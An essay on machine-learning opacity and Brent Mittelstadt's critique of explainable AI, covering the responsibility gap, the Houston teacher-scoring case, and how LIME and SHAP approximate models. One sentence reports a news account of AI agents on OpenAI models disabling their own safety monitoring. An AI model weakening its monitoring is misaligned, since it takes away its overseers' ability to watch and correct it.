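# The black-box problem in machine learning and Mittelstadt's critique of demands for explanation

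## What makes a machine-learning model a black box?

In machine learning, a black box is a trained model whose workings an observer cannot see, or can see but cannot follow. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use models to sort people, who often have no way of finding out why they got their result. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised the label in 2015. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) observes that people have since used it both as a diagnosis that nobody knows how a model works and as a political complaint that opacity blocks public scrutiny.

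Brent Mittelstadt, who works on the ethics of data and AI at the University of Oxford, has written about the problem since 2016, mostly with the lawyer Sandra Wachter, the computer scientist Chris Russell and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He agrees that opacity makes it harder to hold anyone to account, but he criticizes the usual response, which is to call for "explainable AI". He and his co-authors want more and better explanations. They argue that people who call for explainable AI seldom specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose, and that the methods engineers have built in response are ill-suited because they mostly yield simplified approximations of a model.

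### From a written rule to a trained network

A lender could write a rule by hand that approves anyone who earns at least £25,000 a year and owes less than twice their income. A rejected applicant could learn which condition they failed, and whoever wrote the rule could justify the £25,000 threshold or admit that it was a guess.

A neural network gets to its answer by arithmetic. Each of its units, or neurons, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number (the bias) and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The squeezing function in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Suppose a lender has a very small network of this type, with parameters picked here for illustration. Income and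 debt come in units of £100,000, and time in the current job in units of ten years:

- first hidden neuron: h₁ = σ(6 × income + 4 × job − 5)
- second hidden neuron: h₂ = σ(6 × debt + 4 × job − 5)
- output: score = σ(4 × h₁ − 4 × h₂ + 1)

The lender approves any score above 0.5.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60,000 | £10,000 | 2 | 0.91 | approve |
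| A, five years on | £60,000 | £10,000 | 7 | 0.97 | approve |
| B | £30,000 | £50,000 | 2 | 0.60 | approve |
| B, five years on | £30,000 | £50,000 | 7 | 0.46 | refuse |

The hand-written rule approves all four. In the network, five more years in the same job help A slightly but get B rejected, although no line of it contains such a rule. This happens because two neurons both rise with time in the job, but one raises the score and the other lowers it, and the balance depends on income and debt. The network has only eleven parameters (two of them zero), so a patient reader can work this out with a calculator.

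Real networks are far larger, and their parameters come from training. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, uses the standard classroom example of a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. That makes 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 parameters. Training starts with random values for all of them. The program then runs an image with a known label, say a 3, through the network and computes a cost, which is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and the ten correct values (1 for the digit 3, 0 for the rest). Averaging this cost over tens of thousands of images gives a function C of the 13,002 parameters. Its gradient, ∇C, is the direction in which C rises fastest, so the program changes the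 parameters by −η∇C, a small step in the opposite direction, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times, without anyone specifying what a 3 looks like.

The trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly. In *Analyzing our neural network*, 3Blue1Brown describes having hoped that the first hidden layer would pick out short edges and that the next would assemble them into loops and lines. Instead, the weights look "almost random", with some loose blobs. When given an image of pure noise, the network confidently classifies it as a 5.

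So a model's makers can have every number in it and still not know the reasons for its output. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes inspecting a model's weights from surveying them. Students in a first course often write the training code themselves, and anyone with the file can inspect the trained weights, but nobody can survey them, because there are too many, they interact in nonlinear ways, and a partly random process produced them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) even calls deep networks "fully transparent" in the mathematical sense, though the formula has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the thing it predicts.

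*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to decode networks, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. People may not fully understand how models learn, either. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts the philosopher Boge's distinction between opacity about what a network learns and opacity about how it learns, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that designers may not understand the training process even with full access to it. If so, lack of access is not the only cause of opacity.

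### Where the opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which Mittelstadt draws on throughout his work.

Deliberate secrecy is the simplest reason a model is a black box. A lender may keep its model secret to protect a trade secret, or because applicants who knew the formula would game it. The second worry has some basis. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and with it their credit rating, by periodically asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, even though this doesn't change their ability to repay.

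Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. The three formulas above would not help applicant B unless she already knew what a sigmoid was. Burrell's last source is a mismatch between computation in very many dimensions and human reasoning, which uses words and considers a few factors at a time. This mismatch remains even when the model is fully disclosed to someone with a degree in statistics.

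The sources of opacity call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and teaching or an expert adviser can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. If applicant B's lender used a model with 13,002 parameters instead of eleven, a campaign to "open the algorithm" could fully succeed and still leave her as puzzled as before.

Mittelstadt's Oxford Handbook chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, covers most of this with one definition. A trained model is a black box when people cannot comprehend it, either because its internals and rationale are unknown or inaccessible to the observer, or because they are "known but uninterpretable due to their complexity". Secrecy falls under the first half and Burrell's mismatch under the second. Missing skill is harder to place. The eleven-parameter network is known to B once she has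 the formulas, and a statistician would not find it complex, so the definition covers her case only if complexity, like access, depends on the observer.

### The vocabulary

Mittelstadt admits that the field has no settled definitions, and his own are conventions that other authors may contradict. He defines interpretability as the capacity to understand a model and its outputs and to express that understanding in human terms. He also mentions a more practical test from the literature, under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do.

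He then distinguishes a model's *functionality*, the calculation inside it, from its *behaviour*, the output that users and affected people see. The toy lender's functionality is the pair of hidden neurons and how they combine, while its behaviour is the 0.46 that B received. Explaining the behaviour doesn't strictly require a full account of the functionality, because it may be enough to identify one input value that was decisive.

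Accounts of a model also differ in scope. A *global* account covers the whole model or a large set of its outputs, while a *local* one covers a single output or a small group. B wants a local account of her refusal, while a regulator checking whether long-serving employees with debts do systematically worse wants a global one. Mittelstadt thinks that a person can grasp a whole model at once only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions. With larger models, a person may at best be able to grasp one module, such as the weights in a linear model or the splits in a decision tree.

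Approaches to interpretability also differ in when they are applied. *Intrinsic* interpretability comes from restricting a model's complexity at the design stage. *Post hoc* interpretability comes from analysing a finished model without changing it, as the popular tools LIME and SHAP do when they score the inputs behind an output. Post hoc accounts can be global or local, so this distinction is separate from the previous one.

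The term *transparency* causes the most confusion. In the Handbook chapter it refers to how people designed, tested and deployed a system, and who governs it, rather than to the model's arithmetic. A lender would be transparent in this sense if it published its data sources, its test results and the name of the executive responsible, even if nobody understood its model. A lender that printed the hand-written rule on its website but refused to discuss where the £25,000 came from would have an interpretable model without being transparent. Mittelstadt adds *traceability*, which here means keeping the records an investigator would need to reconstruct an explanation after the decision has gone out. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) still used "transparency" for understanding how a model works internally. The chapter's sense is more useful, since "interpretability"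 already covers that of the 2019 paper.

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three levels of understanding: the whole model, its parts, and the training procedure.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The toy lender meets this standard, but the digit network does not, because at ten seconds per multiplication, its 12,960 weights would take 36 hours without a break for one image. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks that human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, despite their reputation. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of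 rules can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A decision-tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs do not, however simple their arithmetic. Even readable weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model shows a positive or negative link between vaccination and flu risk depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Deep networks usually fail for another reason. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that many of them learn abstract properties of their environment that do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

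*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. No such guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote, and the work on learning opacity suggests that there is still none. Lipton remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency either. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be largely unrelated to the one that produced the decision.

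His three levels can conflict in practice. A linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to match a deep network's accuracy. Its training is then still well understood, but its parts are no longer meaningful. Calling one model "more interpretable" than another means almost nothing until someone specifies the level.

### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers defined opacity relative to an observer before most of this literature existed. In 2009 Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The same model can therefore be opaque to an applicant and clear to an engineer, or opaque to someone this year and clear to them next year. Zednik uses this point to criticize papers that treat developers as the only audience worth considering. *A moving target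 in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) includes users, regulators and designers among the people to whom models can be opaque, and reports the view that there are multiple black box problems rather than one.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies cases of opacity by who cannot know the reasons for a decision. In *shallow* opacity, a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided", though it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. The customer's ignorance results from the bank's power and has little to do with the technique. In *standard* opacity, even the analysts who trained the network cannot say how the patterns it found produce the output.

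Müller adds the category of *deep* opacity, in which experts cannot find the answer however hard they try. His examples are mostly questions about data rather than models, such as whether a dataset is anonymous and what someone could derive from it. An analyst can establish what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset, but not what a future method might reveal or what would emerge if someone combined the data with another source. A person's nationality is usually harmless information, but it can single her out if it is rare in the dataset. Müller argues that nobody can therefore give properly informed consent to such uses of their data.

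That is a serious problem for privacy law, but it matters less for the refused loan. B's refusal is a past event with a fixed model and fixed inputs, so its causes do not depend on methods that nobody has invented yet. The experts who cannot explain it are in Müller's standard case, where more research might help.

He also argues that someone who asks why a bank turned her down wants a justification as well as a cause, and suspects that the criterion was a bad one. Tracing the arithmetic shows B the cause, which is that her second hidden neuron rose from 0.23 to 0.69 over five years and this outweighed the rise in the first. The trace is complete and correct, but it doesn't justify counting steady employment against a person in debt.

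### The main papers

Mittelstadt and his co-authors developed their position in five publications:

- **2016:** *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Mittelstadt, Patrick Allo, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Wachter and Floridi, maps six ethical concerns about algorithms, inscrutable evidence among them.
- **2017:** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates no right to an explanation of automated decisions.
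- **2018:** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the inputs that would have produced a different output.
- **2019:** *Explaining Explanations in AI*, by Mittelstadt and colleagues, argues that most explainable-AI methods build approximate models and mislabel them as explanations.
- **2020 or later:** Mittelstadt's Handbook chapter sets out the vocabulary and proposes criteria for judging explanation methods.

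## Why does opacity make it hard to hold anyone to account?

Holding a lender to account means making it answer for a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. That person has to find out what went wrong and who was responsible, and opacity can hide both. *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016) includes this problem in a survey that sorts ethical concerns about algorithms into six kinds.

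### The map

The map follows an algorithm's work from data to consequences. The algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, such as that an applicant will not repay a loan, and that conclusion prompts an action, such as refusing the loan.

Three of the concerns are about evidence. Evidence is *inconclusive* when it consists of correlations, which make a conclusion probable at best and do not establish a cause. It is *misguided* when the data behind it are poor, since no output can be more reliable than its input. It is *inscrutable* when people cannot follow the connection between the data and the conclusion. Two further concerns are about the action based on the evidence. The action can have *unfair outcomes*, such as burdening one ethnic group more than others, even if the evidence for it is flawless. It can also have *transformative effects*, changing how people see and organise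 their world. A recommender system that steers its users' choices may reduce their autonomy without making any single decision they could call wrong.

The remaining concern, *traceability*, applies to the other five because, whatever the harm, someone has to find its cause and then the person responsible. Mittelstadt's Handbook chapter uses the word more narrowly, to mean record-keeping.

Inscrutable evidence is the black-box problem. The Council of Europe's web page *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which restates the map's categories of evidence, says it is reasonable to expect that people can understand and scrutinise how data lead to a conclusion. Inscrutability also makes the other problems harder to find. Suppose a lender's model relies on a chance correlation, or on records that are wrong for one neighbourhood. A readable model would have the same fault, but somebody might spot it.

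Mittelstadt and colleagues also distinguish between two obstacles to oversight. Sometimes oversight is technically infeasible because nobody could follow the algorithm under any conditions. In other cases, people could follow it if they had access to it, the skill to read it or the money to hire someone who can. This distinction is close to Burrell's account of where opacity comes from, with money as an added factor. It is also a good test for claims that nobody can be responsible for what a model does.

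Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the map in 2021, in another article called *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched the literature from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 papers, reviewed 118 of them in full and kept all six categories. The only omission they named was the growing interest in using algorithms for socially good ends. They concluded that the map was still sound, though two of them, Taddeo and Floridi, were assessing a map they had helped to create.

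### Blame and control

The argument from opacity to a lack of accountability goes roughly like this:

1. People can justly blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and acted intentionally.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, its programmer loses part of that control.
3. If people cannot follow the model, they cannot tell whether a bad decision was a single fault or one of many.
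4. The person affected cannot challenge reasons that nobody can state.

The claims about control come from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from ordinary machines. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes this kind of control from manufacturer to user by listing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

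Matthias thinks that learning upsets this arrangement. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery, and that nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Programmers who wrote every statement of a program were responsible for its errors, but those who build a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, even the tests go out of date, and it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. He says society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

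The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. His lift keeps learning after delivery, but the toy lender's parameters are fixed, and its makers could test it for as long as they liked before anyone applied for a loan. They couldn't foresee every decision, but they could estimate how often it goes wrong, and they would have full control over whether to use it. Matthias comes close to conceding this in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He adds that statistics are no help, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, a given lift may still make an error. Statistics can't rule out a particular error, but that doesn't excuse whoever decided that the other 3% were acceptable.

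The 2016 distinction also separates his two examples of impossible supervision. A computer that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building may be too fast for a human to supervise, which is a technical limit. His other example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where there is no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check its diagnoses if someone paid for one to be there.

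Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although under strict liability the law can make a company pay for harm that it neither intended nor could have foreseen. Tsamados and colleagues describe a proposal by Floridi that builds on this idea. Everyone whose actions contributed to the harm would count as fully responsible unless they could show otherwise, and the purpose would be to correct mistakes rather than to punish. That would give the victim someone to turn to. Anyone who thinks that blame requires intention will object that the moral gap remains, and I see no way for the proposal to avoid this, since it deliberately separates responsibility from intention.

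The idea of a responsibility gap can also give companies a convenient way to avoid blame. Tsamados and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for blaming an algorithm to distance oneself from a wrong. In their example, Facebook's advertising system offered ProPublica journalists an audience category for people who hate Jews. The company explained that algorithms had created the category from users' own responses, and that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. A negligent manufacturer would give the same explanation as one that is innocent under Matthias's argument, so the explanation alone is not enough to tell them apart.

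### A single fault or a pattern?

Anyone who wants to correct a bad decision, whether or not they blame someone for it, needs to know if there are others like it. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that finding out may be impossible with a learning algorithm that people can neither interpret nor predict well.

Suppose Applicant B, whom the toy lender refused after seven years in her job, compares her result with those of two colleagues who have the same income and debt. One has been in the job for two years and the other for ten, and the lender approved both. The network refuses everyone with that income and debt who has spent five to eight years in the job, and approves those with fewer or more. But from the three cases she can see, her refusal looks like a glitch.

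Anyone who can run the network can find this pattern without understanding the hidden neurons, by holding income and debt fixed, varying the years and watching the score. B cannot do this, but only because she has no access to the network. Even with access, larger models have too many possible input combinations to test them all. The digit-reading network has 784 inputs, and trying just two values for each, in every combination, would take about 10^236 runs. Testers therefore have to decide what to look for, and may miss a pattern that nobody suspected.

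Frequent revision makes it even harder to hold anyone to account. Tsamados and colleagues point out that Google continually revises its search algorithm, and warn that developers can use such changes to obscure an algorithm's history. By the time someone complains, the version that produced the result may be gone. A company can solve this problem by keeping records of past versions.

### The Houston teachers

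People can at least ask a human loan officer for reasons, but nobody would show teachers in Houston how their scores were calculated. In 2017, a federal court considered whether their employer could dismiss them over those scores.

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compares the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the state average. It divides the difference by its standard error to get an index, which determines which of five ratings the teacher receives. An index below −2 gives the lowest rating. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

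The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little anyone could check the scores that SAS's software gave teachers. SAS kept its code secret even from the school district, which did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Anything from a typing error to a bug could make a score wrong, and a difference of a few hundredths could move a teacher into another category. Even when the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

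Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. Smith agreed with the teachers that they, too, were entitled to test the accuracy of the evidence against them. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency bases employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

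This ruling let the teachers' claim go forward but was not a final judgment. The district settled in October 2017 and, according to the union's announcement (reproduced in Ravitch, 2017, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*), agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this effectively ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. Amrein-Beardsley, an expert witness for the teachers, calls the ruling a significant departure from earlier federal decisions.

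Much of the opacity in Houston came from secrecy. Nothing in the opinion suggests that specialists with the full code and data would have been unable to understand EVAAS. But a teacher would have needed more than the code to check her own score. Because each score depends on a comparison with other teachers' pupils, she would also have needed all of those pupils' test results. Lack of access is less likely to explain the opacity at OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two cases in which AI agents running on its own models had weakened its safety monitoring.

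The case also suggests that somebody can still be held to account when a system is a black box. The court examined the district's decision to rely on scores that nobody could check, and the opacity counted against the district. The court did not need to know whether there was an error or who had made it. This route is open only against public bodies, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restrains the state, so Applicant B could not use it against a private lender.

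The teachers also argued that the scores were an irrational way to identify effective teachers. Smith rejected this argument, reasoning that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. By "accuracy" he meant that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. In Müller's terms, the teachers could demand to verify the cause of a rating but not its justification.

### Opacity as a choice

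Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) that institutions often choose opacity because they benefit from it, and he objects to the assumption that opacity is a fact about the technology. Matthias seems to have moved toward this view. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

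Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an acute illness. An investigation by the news outlet STAT found that managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The company could have published all of these rates without revealing any code. After the company had resisted for years, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal policies, training materials and other documents.

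The successful patients apparently did not need the model's reasons, because their doctors could testify that they needed care. Houston's teachers had no such independent evidence. As Smith observed, a drug test detects a physical substance, while EVAAS is supposed to measure an intangible trait by a disputed method. The lack of stated reasons therefore does the most harm when the model's output is the main evidence on the disputed question. B's loan is an intermediate case, because she can show that she has always paid her debts but not that she will keep doing so.

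Cofone answers the worry that people would game a system they understood by arguing that gaming requires a criterion they can easily change without becoming more deserving. Lipton's borrowers, who improved their credit rating by asking for higher limits, fit this description, so a lender has some reason to keep that criterion secret. It has much less reason to hide that it considers payment history, because people who improve theirs by paying on time become better risks. Cofone also gives little weight to trade secrecy claims when the public pays for a system or when it makes regulated decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. He suggests giving different audiences different information: overall results for the public, detailed validation studies for regulators, and code for independent auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement.

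A single case cannot show that the black box is *usually* a choice, and Cofone accepts that some opacity is technical. Even when opacity is technical, somebody decided to use that model for that purpose. Tsamados and colleagues cite the business ethicist Kirsten Martin's warning that the difficulty of explaining such systems should not encourage people to build complex ones to avoid responsibility. The objection therefore weakens Matthias's argument more than it weakens the 2016 paper, which already counted secrecy among the causes of opacity.

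Forcing institutions to disclose more can help when they have chosen opacity, but Mittelstadt and colleagues warned in 2016 against treating transparency as a cure-all. People have to be able to understand information as well as obtain it, and disclosure can conflict with other people's privacy. In Houston, letting one teacher check her score would have meant showing her the test results of children she had never taught.

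Tsamados and colleagues describe transparency as a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it has no ethical value of its own but can help or hinder things that do. Too much information can overwhelm people and make a system more opaque to them. It can also favour applicants with the skills to exploit it. Tsamados and colleagues want people who call for transparency to specify what they need to know, and about which part of a system, since someone who suspects bad data has little use for a description of the model.

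## What is wrong with explaining a black box by a simpler model?

When asked to explain a model's output, engineers often fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present it as the explanation. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this second model is closer to a scientific model, such as Newton's physics, than to an explanation. An expert who knows where it is inaccurate can use it well, but it can mislead anyone else. Its builders must also make technical choices that change the result, often with no fact about the black box to guide them. LIME and SHAP illustrate both problems.

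### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain single outputs of any model they could run, whatever was inside it. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME works in five steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
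2. It makes many altered copies by switching random parts off, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. It runs every copy through the black box and records the output.
4. It gives each copy z a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear model g to the weighted results, using at most K of the parts.

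The linear model g has one coefficient for each part it uses, and its output is the sum of the coefficients of the parts that are present. LIME fits these coefficients by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies z, where f is the black box and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The user sees the coefficients as a short list of words or as highlighted patches of the photograph.

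Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right about 94% of posts it had not trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of this collection that would not help classify posts from elsewhere.

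Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin admit that their method, LIME, has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. And if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear model to find. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the input and telling the user the result.

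### How SHAP works

SHAP takes its method from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes with each. Because the change can depend on which features are already there, it averages over every possible order. The credit φᵢ of feature i, out of M features, is

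φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so something has to stand in for the absent ones. The simplest option is to use the values of a reference person. Take the toy lender's refusal of applicant B after seven years in her job (a score of 0.46), and use applicant A after two years (0.91) as the reference. Starting from A's values, change the three features to B's in each of the six possible orders. Changing the years in the job first raises the score by 0.06, but changing them last lowers it by 0.14. The averages over all six orders are:

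| Feature | A's value | B's value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £60,000 | £30,000 | −0.21 |
| Debt | £10,000 | £50,000 | −0.22 |
| Years in job | 2 | 7 | −0.01 |

Apart from rounding, the credits add up to the difference between the two scores. B would conclude from this table that her years in the job hardly mattered, but she would have got the loan if she had been in the job for only two years.

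Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley's formula with a theorem. Among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley's formula meets their three conditions: the credits add up to the output (*local accuracy*), absent features get no credit (*missingness*), and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (*consistency*). The theorem holds only once someone has decided what stands in for a missing feature.

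### The comparison with scientific models

Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". Mittelstadt and colleagues think this changes the meaning of "explanation". They cite the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful, and argue that most research on explainable AI produces models in Box's sense and calls them explanations.

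Newtonian physics is their main example. It is good enough for most everyday engineering, but it breaks down at very large and very small scales, and GPS would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know these limits.

They describe such knowledge in terms borrowed from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A model's *positive analogies* are the properties it is known to share with the thing it represents, and its *negative analogies* are those it is known not to share. Its *neutral analogies* are properties that may or may not be shared, since nobody yet knows.

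A straight line fitted to the toy lender has all three kinds of analogy. With B's income and debt held fixed, the line that matches the lender's behaviour exactly at seven years in the job rises by about 0.01 a year. The lender's score also rises with time in the job close to seven years, so this is a positive analogy. But at two years the line gives B a score of 0.41, which would be a refusal, while the lender would give her 0.60 and approve her. That is a negative analogy for someone who has checked. For anyone who has seen only the line, everything away from seven years is neutral, and they can't tell this from the line itself.

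Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that an approximation can be a reliable explanation only for people who understand its limits. Domain experts may already know these limits, and technicians can work within a range that somebody has tested. An applicant given a list of coefficients has neither advantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize the field for generally avoiding the work of testing its approximations and establishing where they hold. Ribeiro and colleagues had at least proposed reporting how well LIME fits, though B would not have learned about the approval at two years from a good fit near her case.

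This argument is about what a reader needs to know. The 2019 paper involved no user tests, so it does not show whether lay people are misled. The philosopher Emily Sullivan nevertheless credits it with finding that users consider LIME and SHAP unintuitive.

An approximation can be simple, accurate or valid over a wide range of inputs, but improving it in one respect usually makes it worse in another. B's line is simple, and accurate for about a year on either side. To cover her whole career, it would have to either bend, which would make it harder to read, or stay straight and be somewhat wrong everywhere. With three features and eleven parameters, the curve would still be manageable, but with hundreds of features it would be another black box.

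### Curvature, interaction and the choice of baseline

Some of the technical faults that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe come from approximating the black box with straight lines. They adapt an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learned that it had three wings, she would still think it was a bee that had lost one, but if she learned that it had two, she might decide it was a fly. The effect of losing a wing depends on how many are left, a problem called *curvature*, so no single number describes how much wings matter to her belief.

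The same example shows the problem of *interaction*. She would accept that the creature was a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. Neither feature affects her belief without the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether the belief depends entirely on the legs, entirely on the wings or weakly on both. A linear model must still give each feature its own coefficient.

Engineers have dealt with curvature in two main ways. One is to compute the gradient, which measures the effect of an infinitely small change. The gradient is precise, but it applies only at a single point and can change abruptly from one input to the next. The other is to switch a feature off, as LIME does. The two methods can give correct answers with opposite signs. For B's years in the job, the gradient is slightly positive, but replacing her seven years with two shows that the extra years lower the model's output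 by 0.14.

Switching a feature off requires a *baseline*, a value that counts as "off". For words the choice is easy, since a message can lack a word. But if a loan model only accepts applications with valid salaries, the salary can't be removed, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it is unclear which other salary to use. B's £30,000 lowers her score by 0.35 compared with a baseline of £60,000, but raises it by 0.13 compared with £20,000. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) agrees that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, also calls the choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary" and says that it heavily influences the result.

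With images, the choice of baseline can determine which features appear to affect the model's output. If switching pixels off means turning them grey, pixels that were already grey appear to have no effect, because they don't change. If it means blurring them, the image loses fine texture but keeps its colours, so colour appears to have no effect.

Averaging over many people avoids having to pick one reference person, but it raises the question of which people to include. Suppose SHAP is given only an applicant's postcode and must fill in the rest. It could draw incomes from the whole population, though this can create combinations that never occur, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Or it could draw only from people in that postcode. If they tend to be rich, adding the postcode raises the expected score, so the postcode gets credit even if the lender's model never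 uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that such choices lead to very different results, including credit for features that a model does not use. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem does settle the formula once the other choices are made, though those choices can matter more than the formula.

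Finally, the builder of a simpler model must choose a *weighting*, which determines where errors matter most. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, while a linear model of them has only eleven numbers to set, ten coefficients and a constant, so it can't match the black box everywhere. LIME gives more weight to combinations near the actual case. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe another method, DeepLIFT, as using only the combinations right next to that case, and SHAP as weighting all combinations uniformly. They are wrong about SHAP, whose weights depend on how many features are on. With four features, a combination with one or three of them on counts twice as much as a combination with two. This mistake does not affect their argument that nobody can say in advance that any of these weightings is better than the others.

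### Two features and three answers

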